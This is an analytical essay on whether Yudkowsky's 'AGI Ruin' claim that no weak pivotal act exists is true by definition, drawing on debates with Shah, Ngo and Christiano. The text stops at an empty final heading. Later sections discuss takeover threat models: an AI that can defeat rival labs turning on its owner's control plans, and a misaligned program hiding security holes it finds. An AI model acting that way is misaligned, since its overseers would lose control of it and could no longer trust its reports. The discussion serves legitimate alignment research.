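# Is the claim that no weak pivotal act exists true by definition?

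## What is a weak pivotal act, and what exactly is said not to exist?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Researchers do not yet know how to ensure that such a machine has the goals its makers intend, a problem they call alignment. Some of them expect that a powerful AGI with the wrong goals would kill everyone. One cautious response is to build only systems too weak to do much harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this response fails. In *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he put it this way: "There are no pivotal weak acts."

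A pivotal act is, roughly, something that decisively improves humanity's prospects. A weak pivotal act is one that an AI could carry out while still too weak to be dangerous. The claim that no such act exists is repeated more often than it is explained. In *Is this a weak pivotal act*, a reader reports seeing the claim often without learning what it means, and wrongly guesses that "weak" might have to do with being passive or staying within the law.

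The wording also suggests that the claim might be true by definition. If "weak" just means "unable to do anything drastic" and "pivotal" just means "drastic", then no act can be both, and nothing anyone learns about AI could count for or against the claim. Whether this is the case depends on what Yudkowsky means by these terms and how much he claims with them.

### What makes an act pivotal

The term first appeared in 2015 on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas in alignment. According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a June 2022 post, it caught on only when MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and most people who picked it up then worked out its meaning from context and never read the definition.

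That definition, in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, covers "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The word "positive" was added later. Until November 2021, the page called any event pivotal if it settled humanity's future or drastically changed the odds, for better or worse, so an AI that wiped out its makers was as pivotal as one that saved them. The answer to how hard pivotal acts are therefore depended heavily on whether destroying the world counted, since destruction looks much easier. The page then changed, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to match how researchers had come to use the term. A pivotal act is now a good event that secures a good future for humanity or greatly raises the chance of one, and the bad events are called "existential catastrophe".

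Under the old wording, the claim that a harmless AI could not do anything pivotal included the claim that a harmless AI could not destroy the world, which is true by definition. The new wording removes that part and leaves only the part that people argue about.

The page's examples of possible pivotal acts include raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive today, copying human researchers into computers and running them at great speed, and preventing hostile superintelligences from arising at all. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market are not pivotal. A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case. The definition is deliberately narrow because people are expected to stretch the term.

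In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses an even narrower definition, in which a pivotal act is one that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". Fifty researchers running at ten thousand times normal speed would be a pivotal achievement by Arbital's standard, even though, according to its page, they might still fail to solve alignment. By the standard of *AGI Ruin*, they would count only if their work stopped the next dangerous AGI in time. Anyone who disputes the claim that no weak pivotal act exists should therefore say which standard they mean.

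### The sponge and the GPUs

The claim comes from an argument about competition. In point 4 of the list, Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so as well. He argues in point 5 that nobody can therefore just build a very weak system and declare victory, because someone else will later build a strong one. He gives the example of a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does nothing to stop Facebook AI Research, his stand-in for a careless competitor, from destroying the world six months later.

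People often suggest to him that developers should use AI only for some particular task that seems safe. He replies either that the task in fact needs very powerful thinking or, more often by his account, that an AI restricted to that task would leave the competitor free to carry on.

Yudkowsky had been making this argument for years under the name "safe but useless". *Safe but useless* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains it with scissors. Safety scissors just sharp enough to cut paper can still do some damage if a child works at it. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them safer, but then they no longer cut paper. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, from the online supplement to his later book with Nate Soares, uses the same phrase, with the example of a computer buried under a dozen metres of concrete.

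Point 6 is about what a useful system would have to do. Yudkowsky's usual example is "burn all GPUs", in which an AGI designs and releases tiny machines to destroy all graphics processing units, the chips developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this, because the machines would have to find their targets all over an open and complicated world, which would make the job needlessly hard to do safely. He uses the example to gauge how powerful an act would have to be to stop everybody else, and calls it "a mild overestimate".

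Yudkowsky had used the same stand-in, with the verb "melt", in Ngo and Yudkowsky, a September 2021 conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo that MIRI later published. He explained there that he used a stand-in because every act strong enough to work lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that respectable people are willing to discuss. He said that he had a different and easier act in mind, but he did not say what it was.

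So he thinks the true minimum is somewhat easier than burning all GPUs, though he never says by how much. It could also be harder. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a post written after the release of GPT-5, asks what would stop people from building new chips once the old ones were gone. If nothing would, burning all GPUs would not be enough. Either way, the answer depends on facts about chips, factories and governments, so a definition can't settle the disagreement.

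### The three conditions in point 7

Point 7 opens with the observation that nobody in Yudkowsky's community has managed to name a weak pivotal act, and explains the failure by saying that "nothing like that exists". The sentence that does this is long, but it sets three conditions. Put more formally, the claim is that there is no AI system S and no act A such that

1. S is passively safe;
2. by doing A, S would prevent any other AGI from destroying the world;
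3. people cannot already do A without waiting for AI.

A system is *passively safe* if, like a sponge, it is safe because it lacks the ability to do great harm, whatever its goals. In point 9, Yudkowsky says an AGI doing something pivotal is not passively safe. He compares it to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as people actively maintain the features that keep it from melting down. He is less clear about how much harm a passively safe system might still do. In point 10, he describes a passively safe level of ability as one at which even a misaligned system, one whose goals its makers did not intend, poses no threat at all. Elsewhere, the danger he has in mind is the death of everyone on Earth. Many systems fall between these two standards because they could cause real damage but could not kill everyone.

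The second condition sets how much the act must accomplish, and its time limit varies. In point 5 the competitor destroys the world after six months, in point 6 after "six months or three years", in point 7 after one year and in point 11 after two. Yudkowsky evidently means these as rough figures, but an act that bought exactly eighteen months would meet some of them and miss others. He gives an example that would miss all of them, which is setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to argue with people in a scientifically literate way. He grants that this might be "cool", but the competitor would go on working.

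The third condition, the easiest to overlook, is there because the claim is about what AI could add. As Yudkowsky told Ngo, if saving the world did not require superintelligence, "we could go do that thing right now", and he knew of no such thing that people could do. A treaty or some bold plan that stopped every dangerous project without using AI would be a pivotal act and would make the world safer, but it would not refute the claim that no weak pivotal act exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who says that he does not work in safety, raises this possibility in *On AGI Ruin*, his point-by-point reply. He sees no particular reason why people could not do the dangerous thinking themselves and carry out a pivotal act on their own.

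A counterexample has to meet all three conditions. The chatbot on Twitter meets the first and fails the second. The chip-burning machines meet the second and third, but whatever could design them would be very far from passively safe.

### How much the claim denies

Yudkowsky states the claim more strongly in some places than in others. In point 7 he says categorically that no weak pivotal act exists, that there is no reason why one should, and that there is no hidden one for a clever person to find.

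Point 11 concerns how an AI would learn what it needs to know. Developers can cheaply let a system practise a safe skill millions of times, but they can't let it fail a thousand times at burning all GPUs, if only because people would notice. Yudkowsky first denies that a skill learned entirely in safe practice could be enough to save the world ("There is no pivotal act this weak"), then weakens this in the same sentence to "no known case". He adds that weak pivotal acts of this sort "aren't known", and that people have looked for them. How much a failed search proves is a question about evidence, not about what the words mean.

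In point 30 he considers another kind of weakness. Here the AI may be powerful, but it only produces a plan, which people check before anyone acts on it. He rejects this too, as "another form of pivotal weak act which does not exist", because he thinks a plan good enough to save the world would rest on facts its human checkers did not know. "Weak" can therefore describe the machine, the training or the plan, and an argument against one does not necessarily apply to the others.

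In the preamble, Yudkowsky writes that nothing on the list is about anything being impossible in principle. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple methods that turn out to work, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. The list is about what humanity is on course to manage in practice, in the time available, when the first serious mistake is fatal. He had similarly told Ngo that his model of intelligence ruled out "very very little".

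This is good evidence of what he intends, because someone who thought "weak pivotal act" was a contradiction in terms would have to call such an act impossible in principle, even with a textbook. But his intention doesn't settle the matter, since a writer can mean to describe the world and still choose words that make the claim true by definition.

Readers have interpreted the claim more and less strongly. In Mowshowitz's summary, all *known* pivotal acts require a powerful AGI. He mostly agrees with that, but hopes there is a path nobody has found yet. Andrew Critch, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes the categorical version from point 7 and says he believes it is correct. His agreement carries some weight because he disagrees with the plans Yudkowsky builds on it. He thinks it would be safer for many parties to bring about the good outcome together than for one laboratory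 to attempt it alone.

### True by definition, substantive, falsifiable

A statement is *true by definition* when the meanings of its words alone make it true. The standard example is "No bachelor is married", which we can know without checking any bachelors.

A statement is *substantive* if it could be false without any change in what its words mean. For example, "No bachelor in this street owns a piano" may well be true, but it would become false if a bachelor who owns a piano moved in.

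A statement is *falsifiable* when some possible observation would count against it. "The last bus leaves at eleven" is falsifiable because anyone can wait at the stop after eleven and see whether another bus comes.

Falsifiable statements are substantive, but a substantive statement may be impossible to test in practice. "Somebody sneezed on this spot ten thousand years ago" is either true or false, and no one will ever find out which. The claim that no weak pivotal act exists could be similarly hard to test, because such an act might exist without anyone thinking of it, and a person who tried one might not learn for years whether it had worked.

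Yudkowsky's scissors example shows how easily a substantive claim can become true by definition. "No scissors can cut paper and be safe for a toddler" is a claim about steel, paper and skin, and a clever designer might prove it wrong. But if a sceptic rejects a promising pair on the grounds that anything able to cut paper is unsafe, the claim can no longer be refuted, because "safe" now means "unable to cut". The charge against Yudkowsky is that he uses "passively safe" and "pivotal" in this way, so that any system able to stop other AIs counts as dangerous simply because it can stop them.

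Mowshowitz's milder wording would not answer the charge, because if the definitions rule out weak pivotal acts, then no one can know of one, just as no one can know of a married bachelor.

The answer matters because Yudkowsky uses the claim to reject a whole class of alignment proposals. He writes in point 6 that many clever-sounding ones fail once somebody asks how they would help align a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. A developer who accepts this will see little hope in relying on weak, fairly safe systems and will conclude that someone must eventually run a dangerous one and get it right the first time.

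According to a commenter on the EA Forum copy of *AGI Ruin*, other researchers expect AI to improve gradually, with plenty of early warnings and smaller disasters along the way. They would rather get better at overseeing the systems that come before AGI, and they see no need for a single decisive act by one project. The claim that no weak pivotal act exists is a serious reason to doubt that weaker systems will be enough if it is a discovery about the world, but not if it follows only from how Yudkowsky defines his terms.

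## Do the definitions alone make the claim true?

Call a task W if an AI could do it while still being safe through weakness, P if doing it would be pivotal, and N if people can't do it now without AI. The claim is then that no task is W, P and N at once. This is true by definition only if the meanings of W, P and N contradict one another, as "married" contradicts "bachelor". They don't if "weak" means what Yudkowsky's writings suggest. One other meaning of "weak" would come close to making the claim true by definition, as the critics say it is.

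Some pairs are clearly compatible. Burning all GPUs is both P and N. Beating the world chess champion every time is both W and N, since a chess program can do it without endangering anyone, and no person can do it.

That leaves W and P, which Yudkowsky seems to treat as compatible. In point 7 of *AGI Ruin*, he describes an act that is both weak and pivotal, then adds "and yet also we can't just go do that right now". He wouldn't need this extra condition if he thought nothing could be both. For example, if a treaty could stop every dangerous project and a harmless AI could negotiate it, the treaty would be both W and P.

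Three conditions can be inconsistent even when any two of them are consistent. Take the statements that Ann is taller than Bob, Bob is taller than Carol, and Carol is taller than Ann. Any two can be true together, but all three cannot. A critic who thinks the claim is true by definition can therefore argue either that "weak" contradicts "pivotal" after all, or that any task that is both W and P must fail N.

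### Inert, harmless or low-scoring

"Weak" could mean several things. An *inert* AI can't cause any world-scale change, good or bad. A *harmless* AI can't cause a catastrophe, even if misaligned. A *low-scoring* AI scores below some fixed level on a test of ability.

If "weak" means inert, the claim is nearly true by definition. A pivotal act is a change on a global scale, so an inert AI can't perform one, whatever we discover about chips or robots.

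One passage on Arbital comes close to making the claim true by definition. It suggests thinking of an "advanced agent" as one with "enough cognitive capacity to cause an astronomically significant event, positive or negative". The phrase covers both saving the world and destroying it. If a weak AI is one that isn't advanced in this sense, then it can't save the world.

The rest of the page does not fit this reading well. According to Arbital, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would make an AI "a whole lot safer to build" if it did that act and not some other things. The page calls this "not a trivial question", on the grounds that most interesting tasks turn out to need general cognitive abilities. Its examples of possible pivotal acts include several for a "limited Task AGI", a general system that people use only for particular jobs. Such a system might be safer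 than the alternatives without being passively safe, so Arbital's question isn't quite the one Yudkowsky answers in point 7. But Arbital's question would make no sense if an AI's danger and its usefulness were the same thing.

*AGI Ruin* supports the harmless reading, since point 10 ties passive safety to the absence of any threat. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* interprets the term similarly, saying that a useful AGI would not be passively safe because it "would have the ability to destroy the world".

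In point 3 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives examples of what makes a level of intelligence dangerous. A system might be smart enough to design microscopic machines, get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to put the ingredients together. It might be able to break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or it might be able to manipulate people as if they were machinery and have some two-way contact with them. None of these examples depends on how much good the system could do.

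Another of his examples is closer to a pivotal act: a system that, like the chip-burning AI, can build microscopic machines and has explicit permission to do so. Even here the danger comes from the machines, so a pivotal act that didn't need them would not carry that danger.

If "weak" means harmless, W and P are about different effects. W is the inability to kill everyone, and P is the ability to stop anyone else from building an AI that would. A smoke alarm can save everybody in a building but can't burn it down, and it needs very little power because people want to leave a burning building. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers are different. In point 7, he says people can't solve the problem now because they face others who "don't want to be solved" and are about as capable as they are. This may well be true, but it is a fact about the developers, who could change their minds.

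He also writes that it takes a lot of power to do something "to the current world" that prevents every other AGI. How much power it takes depends on what that world is like, and he has changed his estimate at least once. In comments printed with Ngo's document, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Yudkowsky and others discussed how hard it would be to ban advanced AI everywhere. Carl Shulman pointed out that the most advanced chips all depend on a single supply chain, which runs through one maker of chip-printing machines, ASML. Yudkowsky replied that he had "updated somewhat". He thought a lock on AI chips might need only the level of international cooperation seen in the First World War, not the Second, though it might not last long if other countries copied the supply chain. If the difficulty of stopping everybody followed from the word "pivotal", the number of companies that can make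 such machines would be irrelevant.

If "weak" means low-scoring, it is even clearer that the claim isn't true by definition. Someone could decide in advance to count an AI as weak if, say, it can't finish programming jobs that take a skilled person more than a day, and then look for a pivotal act that such an AI could perform. But the score may have little to do with safety, since an AI could be bad at programming and still be very good at designing viruses.

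Yudkowsky never gives a cut-off of this kind. The closest he comes in *AGI Ruin* is saying that anything "substantially smarter than you" is a threat at any realistic level of capability. That comparison with people is too rough to grade a particular system.

### Weak machines and the people who use them

Even if "weak" meant unable to do anything drastic by itself, the claim might not be true by definition alone, because people can act on what a weak AI produces. Such an AI might supply a formula or a design that lets people perform a pivotal act, and the definitions don't settle whether any such formula or design exists.

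A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* proposes, roughly, that developers build a narrow AI and hide enough about the physical world and human biology from it that it couldn't plan a takeover. They would tell it only what it needed to give useful answers, and use only the answers they could check or test. Its ignorance would keep the AI weak without weakening the people who used its answers.

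The definition of "inert" can close this gap too. If an AI counts as inert only when nobody could change the world with its output, then nobody can perform a pivotal act with an inert AI's help, and the claim is again true by definition. So it matters whether Yudkowsky counts what people do with an AI's output when judging whether the AI is inert.

In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), Yudkowsky responds to a newsletter summary that Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had drafted of Yudkowsky's debate with Ngo. One idea in the summary was an AI that only states plans and never carries them out. Yudkowsky replied that this is no significant improvement if the plans are supposed to be powerful enough, "in human hands", to save the world. The plans could instead be so weak that nothing very big would happen when people followed them, but he wrote that this would make the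 AI "strategically isomorphic to a rock", meaning that it would affect the outcome about as much as a rock would.

The later edition of *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website fits this broad way of counting. It changes "pivotal weak act" to "pivotal weak use" but keeps the same conditions, and people who follow an AI's plans are using that AI.

Yudkowsky's reply makes every plan either dangerous or useless. He worries that a powerful but harmful plan could get past the people who check it. The reply can look like a trick, and it would be one if he called a plan dangerous merely because it had large effects.

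Shah accepts that this could happen but disagrees about when. In Shah and Yudkowsky, he argues that a plan carried out by people can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to see where it is leading. He thinks there is a real chance that people could still see where a plan was leading when AI first became intelligent enough for a pivotal act. He and Yudkowsky mean the same thing by "plan" and "extinction", but they disagree about how hard it is to understand the plans that would be good enough for a pivotal act.

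### Nanobots that eat only evil AGIs

One reader came close to deciding the question from the definition alone. *Is this a weak pivotal act* asks about an AI that creates nanobots (robots too small to see) that eat only evil AGIs. The reader thinks other AI labs would like these nanobots because the labs could then build whatever they wanted and stop worrying about safety.

Someone replied that an act is not weak if it depends on an aligned AGI and would fail catastrophically with a misaligned one. The asker conceded that the task is "very hard (probably impossible)" under this definition.

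A critic could point out that the asker had learned only what a word meant, and nothing new about robots or AI, yet this was enough to turn a promising idea into a probably impossible one.

But the definition alone did not do this. The asker presumably already believed that only an extremely capable AI could design such robots. Someone who thought a mediocre AI could design them would have concluded from the same definition that this was a weak pivotal act. The asker also said that a weak pivotal act is very hard to find, which is an odd way to describe something that is impossible by definition.

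The question is confusing partly because the robots sound harmless. If they worked, they would eat evil AGIs and leave everyone else alone. But the definition is about the AI that designs them, and an AI that could design them could probably also design robots that hunt down people.

Other replies in the thread raised engineering problems: the robots would be extremely hard to make, would have to compete with living things for fuel, and might start eating something else if a mutation got past their error correction. There would be no reason to raise these problems if the definition alone settled the question.

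### The squeeze

Some defenders of the claim have an argument that, if it worked, would make all three conditions clash. It appeared in a 2022 online thread, after a reader asked how anyone could be so confident that there are no weak pivotal acts when it is hard to prove a negative. Somebody answered, in effect:

1. An AI that is safe without being aligned must be weak.
2. An AI that weak can't do anything that a committed group of people couldn't do without it.
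3. So if you can name a pivotal act that such an AI could do, people could do it without the AI.

Any task that is both W and P would then fail N. According to the argument, any AI strong enough to add something is too dangerous, so no weak pivotal act exists.

The commenter also suggested that people who knew how to stop all future AGIs would "in a sense" have solved alignment already. This goes too far, because a treaty that closed every AI laboratory would stop future AGIs without anyone learning how to give a machine the right goals.

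Yudkowsky uses a quick version of the squeeze himself. In Shah and Yudkowsky, he says that when people suggest doing something weak with AGI, he often answers, "Oh how about we start on that right now using humans, then". Shah had mentioned, among other things, that AI could help with literature reviews. Yudkowsky replied that if this were enough to prevent extinction, people should be trying to spend at least $50 million on literature reviews today. He added that if they couldn't find a way to spend the money well, they also couldn't build the data set to train a narrow AI to do the reviews. Shah said that spending $50 million on good personal assistants didn't seem crazy to him, but he agreed that this was not the main thing to be thinking about.

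Step 2 is the weak point of the squeeze, because "too weak to be dangerous" does not mean "no better than a committed group of people". The argument needs a hidden premise that AI becomes dangerous by the time it can do something organised people can't. This would have to be true of every ability that might matter for a pivotal act, including speed, low cost and skill in a single field.

Speed is a problem because step 2 is about what people *could* do, while N is about what they can do *now*. According to *AGI Ruin*, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, gives the similar example of AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of Go and was far better than any human player three days later. Suppose a harmless AI could do in a year some piece of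 research that would take a committed group of people three centuries. The group could do the research, in a sense, but a competitor would destroy the world long before they finished. Hiring more people would help only if they could all work on it at the same time.

Cost causes a similar problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that a job takes a million years of expert labour at $200,000 a year. People could do it for $200 billion, if they could find the money and a million suitable experts. A harmless program that did a year's worth of the work for $100 would finish the job for $100 million. Yudkowsky's reply about literature reviews is a good one when an AI would do something at roughly the price people already pay, but not when the AI would be two thousand times cheaper, since people may have left the job undone simply because they couldn't afford it.

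His point about data also has exceptions. AlphaZero needed no examples of human play, but it could rely on the rules of Go to determine who had won, and there is no comparably simple test of whether a literature review is good.

Superhuman skill in one field is a bigger problem, because it makes step 2 plainly false. Ngo points out that AIs nowhere near general intelligence have mastered chess, Go and protein folding. He describes the chess algorithm as "essentially useless for real-world tasks", so it is about as safe as software can be. Yet no group of grandmasters, however committed, could beat a modern chess program.

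Yudkowsky doesn't deny that narrow systems can do such things. In his comments on Ngo, he says he is "pretty fine with" the idea of an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before the world ends. He is "not so fine" with an AI that designs microscopic machinery for protein-based factories to build. He calls these "legitimately different orders of problem" and says it is "no coincidence" that the machinery, unlike the proof, could lead to a pivotal act.

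Step 2 could therefore be repaired to say that a harmless AI may outdo people at many things, but never at anything that would be enough for a pivotal act. The repaired step may be true, but it can't support the claim that there are no weak pivotal acts, because it restates that claim. So the squeeze doesn't show that W, P and N contradict one another. It is still useful to ask anyone who proposes saving the world with a weak AI why people aren't already doing the job, if it is so valuable and so safe. Sometimes "it's too slow" or "it's too expensive" will be a good answer, but often there won't be one.

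### Nonwet water

The best evidence for the critics is an email that Yudkowsky sent on 6 November 2021. Shah's draft had said that Yudkowsky found it plausible, though unlikely, that narrow AI could do alignment research better than people. In Shah and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky replies that this is "just not plausible". He writes that AI systems that do better alignment research are dangerous "in virtue of the lethally powerful ...", whatever method they use. He says that asking for safely weak systems that can do tasks strong enough to save the world is "almost everywhere a case of asking for nonwet water", and he calls alignment research "an extreme case in point".

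"Nonwet water" sounds like a contradiction in terms, like "married bachelor". The phrase "in virtue of" strengthens that impression because it suggests that the danger is part of the work itself. If being dangerous just meant doing work that could save the world, then by definition no safe system could do such work, and the critics would be right.

The qualifier "almost everywhere" doesn't fit well with the idea that the claim is true by definition. A claim that is true by definition has no exceptions, so it would be odd to say that there are almost no married bachelors. Mathematicians use "almost everywhere" for statements whose exceptions have a total size of zero. For example, almost every number between 0 and 1 is irrational, so a number picked at random has zero probability of being a fraction, even though fractions such as one half exist. It isn't clear whether Yudkowsky meant the phrase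 in this technical sense. If he did, it fits his view that nobody will find a weak pivotal act by chance, but still allows for one to exist. Calling alignment research an "extreme" case also suggests that the claim isn't true by definition, since one request can't be more contradictory than another.

Water isn't wet by definition either. Whether it wets a surface depends on how strongly its molecules stick to that surface and to one another, which people had to find out by experiment. On a freshly waxed car, for example, water forms beads and leaves most of the surface dry. Water that wetted nothing would be astonishing, but it wouldn't contradict the definition of water. On this interpretation, Yudkowsky is claiming a very strong regularity, in which the ability to save the world and the ability to destroy it nearly always come together because they have the same source.

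Shah suggested a plainer version, that AI systems which help with alignment research enough to make a difference are "almost certainly already dangerous". This version could be false without any change in what its words mean.

He also explained that he had written "plausible" because Yudkowsky, in the earlier debate, had called the same idea "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles we could get". That wording implies that the idea is extremely unlikely but not contradictory, since contradictions can't be ranked by plausibility.

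In the chat that followed, Yudkowsky accused the optimists of changing the meaning of *their* words. Their answers about how powerful and how safe their helpful AI will be are each reasonable, but they describe two different AIs. He says in Shah and Yudkowsky that when someone asks about power, the optimists briefly imagine the AI handing over complete recipes for nanotechnology, and answer that it will be extremely powerful. When someone asks about safety, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem, and answer that it will be extremely safe.

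His remedy is to describe a particular system and ask both questions about it. He does this with the phrase "AIs helping us with alignment", which might mean an AI clever enough to give people the textbook from the future. That AI would be pivotal and would kill them. The phrase might also mean help with literature reviews, which he calls "safe, weak, unpivotal", or using the usual training methods to translate some of a neural network's inner workings into ordinary language. He thinks people should try the last of these but doesn't expect it to be enough.

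He would have had little reason to write both "weak" and "unpivotal" if the first word already implied the second. Three words typed quickly in a chat are little evidence, but they are consistent with the rest of what he wrote.

Shah said he was thinking of the translation of neural networks. He expected Yudkowsky to object that his ideas were either not useful enough or, if useful, not safe. Objections of this form make people suspect a trick with definitions, but Shah's explanation was that Yudkowsky thinks alignment is far harder than Shah does.

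### Two thresholds

A simple model shows how people could agree on every definition and still disagree about the claim. In this model, the ability of AI systems ranges from 0 to 100. The *danger threshold*, *d*, is the lowest level at which a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe. The *usefulness threshold*, *u*, is the lowest level at which a system could carry out a pivotal act. People's present ability, *h*, is on the same scale.

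A system at level *x* is a counterexample to the claim if

*u* ≤ *x* < *d*, and *h* < *u*.

The system is strong enough to be useful but too weak to be dangerous, and people can't yet do the job without it.

| Danger threshold | Usefulness threshold | People's ability | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 30 | None |
| 60 | 40 | 30 | Systems from 40 up to 60 |
| 60 | 40 | 45 | None |

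Suppose that, on a scale of capability, systems can cause a catastrophe from 40 and carry out a pivotal act from 60. Every system that can carry out a pivotal act can then also cause a catastrophe, so the claim is true. Now suppose that the threshold is 60 for a catastrophe and 40 for a pivotal act, and that people are at 30. Every system from 40 up to, but not including, 60 can carry out a pivotal act, can't cause a catastrophe and can do something that people can't. The claim is then false, although the definitions of "weak" and "pivotal" haven't changed.

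If people were at 45, the claim would be true again, but trivially: they could already carry out the pivotal act themselves, and should do so.

In the model, the charge against Yudkowsky would be fair if he took "weak" to mean inert. An AI would then stop being weak as soon as it could change the world for better or worse, so the cut-off for weakness could never be higher than the usefulness threshold. If danger began at 60 and usefulness at 40, the cut-off would be 40. This definition would remove all the counterexamples without changing what any system could do. Yudkowsky doesn't use it, as long as he judges how dangerous a system is by the harm it could do.

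The squeeze assumes that people's ability is at least as high as the danger threshold. Any useful system below the threshold would then be doing something that people can already do. If people are at 30 and the danger threshold is at 60, the assumption is false. Ngo gives a reason to doubt it in Shah and Yudkowsky. Human beings are general intelligences, and they are not all capable of destroying the world, so an AI might be generally intelligent and still be below the danger threshold. He would rather say that Yudkowsky is talking about some level of general intelligence that leads to destruction, while he himself is talking about what systems below that level could do.

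The claim can be true even if AI improves gradually. One critic of *AGI Ruin* complained that it assumes a gulf between weak systems that can't help and strong ones that kill, with nothing useful in between. A defender replied that he did expect a jump but that the argument didn't depend on one. If AI becomes dangerous at capability level 40 and useful at 60, developers whose systems improve one point at a time will still reach the danger first. The defender asked critics to name specific acts they believed would become possible before AI was dangerous, so that people could debate whether each was useful and safe enough.

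Jumps in capability do matter if systems become useful enough for a pivotal act slightly before they become dangerous. Suppose they become useful enough at capability level 40 and dangerous at 41. The claim is then false, but developers who go straight from a system at 38 to one at 43 will never have built a counterexample. Yudkowsky could then be right that nobody should count on using a weak pivotal act, even though he is wrong that none exists.

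Precautions can also move the danger threshold. Shah argues that many approaches that don't solve alignment still raise the level of intelligence at which a misaligned system could cause extinction. If AIs became useful at an intelligence level of 60, and restricting them to stating plans raised the danger threshold from 40 to 65, systems from 60 up to 65 would be useful and safe.

It is less clear that they would be *weak*. Yudkowsky says in a comment on Ngo that an AI that produces plans becomes an agent once somebody adds a switch connecting its output to a motor, so its thinking can hardly be very different from an agent's. Such a system may be safe because nobody has added the switch. Whether this counts as safety through weakness depends on whether we judge the machine alone or together with the people and equipment around it, and the phrase "passively safe" doesn't specify which.

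A single scale is a simplification, because ability has many dimensions. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky himself writes of "intelligence*capability", as though danger depended on the product of two quantities. The two thresholds may also depend on different abilities. Suppose that a pivotal act needed a score of 80 in biology, and that a catastrophe needed 80 in biology and 50 in manipulating people. A system with 80 in biology and 10 in manipulation could perform the pivotal act but couldn't cause the catastrophe. A system with 20 in biology and 90 in manipulation could do neither. Neither system is simply more able than the other, so it would be misleading to ask which threshold comes first. One would have to ask whether anybody can build a system that is good enough at biology and bad enough at manipulation. Yudkowsky thinks that abilities tend to arrive together, because methods that are good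 at solving the problems people want solved are also good at solving the ones they don't.

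## What reasons beyond the definitions support the claim, and how good are they?

The definitions leave open whether AI will become dangerous before it becomes useful enough for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky is sure that it will, so he needs facts about the world to support his view. Some arguments for it are about rival laboratories, and others are about how machines learn. Another is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and haven't found one.

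### Beating rivals and beating owners

The 2022 thread that contains the squeeze also contains a better argument for the claim. One commenter found it "pretty suggestive". Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Other laboratories have plans that would end in disaster, and a pivotal act has to stop those plans.
2. The laboratory that owns the AI is no better defended than the others.
3. An AI that can defeat the others' plans can therefore defeat its owner's plans too, including any plan for keeping it under control.
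4. An AI that can do this is not safe through weakness.

Another reader, not the commenter, supplied step 2. That reader took the point to be that big laboratories spend vast resources defending themselves, so an AI that could get round their defences could probably get round its owner's.

The commenter also admitted that an AI could defeat its owner's plans without ending the world. But such an AI would have full control of the owner's data centre, and Yudkowsky thinks a clever enough AI could use many computers to build something smarter than itself.

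Step 3 doesn't account for how much the owner helps. A bank's lawyers may be able to ruin a rival bank in court, but they probably couldn't ruin their own employer, who pays them, reads their letters and can dismiss them. Similarly, a program that finds holes in a rival's computer security will find the same holes in its owner's, but the owner can run it on its own systems first and fix them. This works only if the program reports every hole it finds. A misaligned program might not report one, and the owner would then be relying on its honesty rather than its weakness.

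The argument is strongest for acts that a laboratory forces on everyone else. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument that a laboratory with enough hard power to control everyone's access to powerful computers could also dictate a new world order. He thinks governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence, and he concludes that ordinary political influence is a better bet than a takeover.

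If other laboratories would welcome the act, the AI doesn't have to defeat their plans, so the argument doesn't apply. Ngo suggested two such acts in Ngo and Yudkowsky. An AI might help monitor every potential AGI project so closely that the United States and China could work on a joint one without either worrying that the other was secretly racing ahead. Or it might produce such alarming evidence of the danger that the most important decision-makers would hold AI back.

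Yudkowsky rejected both. He thinks countries would never accept strict enough monitoring, and that anything laxer would fail once the know-how had spread. He also objected that the AI contributed little to the plan, so people could start now if the idea were any good. As for the evidence, he equated sufficiently compelling arguments with "superhuman manipulation", which he considers about the worst possible field in which to try aligning an AI.

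His objection to monitoring is partly a guess about politics, and it may be a good one. He asks, "why not do it now?" One possible answer is that governments would accept inspections and lack only a reliable way to detect cheating, and a harmless AI might provide one.

His objection to persuasion is weaker, because people can change their minds without being manipulated. A doctor can convince a patient that their leg is broken by showing them the X-ray. Similarly, an AI that tried to deceive its makers in a sealed test could convince politicians without understanding them, though they might still not do enough.

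One commenter in the thread was pessimistic about this because, they said, governments took thirteen years after the discovery of the ozone hole to agree to ban CFCs, the gases that cause it. But the thirteen years run from 1974, when chemists first warned about CFCs, to the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Scientists reported the hole in 1985, so governments agreed two years after the most alarming evidence appeared. However, manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and nobody has an equally profitable replacement for AI.

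The same commenter pointed out that the benefits of AI are large, that nobody knows exactly which research is dangerous, and that new companies can start at any time. If AGI turned out to be easy to build, even hobbyists with a good graphics card might be a concern. So it wouldn't be enough for most developers to welcome the act.

It might be enough to persuade the most powerful governments, since they have police and courts to deal with everyone else. The AI would then not need to overpower anyone. The opposition argument leaves open whether any harmless AI could persuade those governments or give them the tools they lack.

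### Red cars and blue cars

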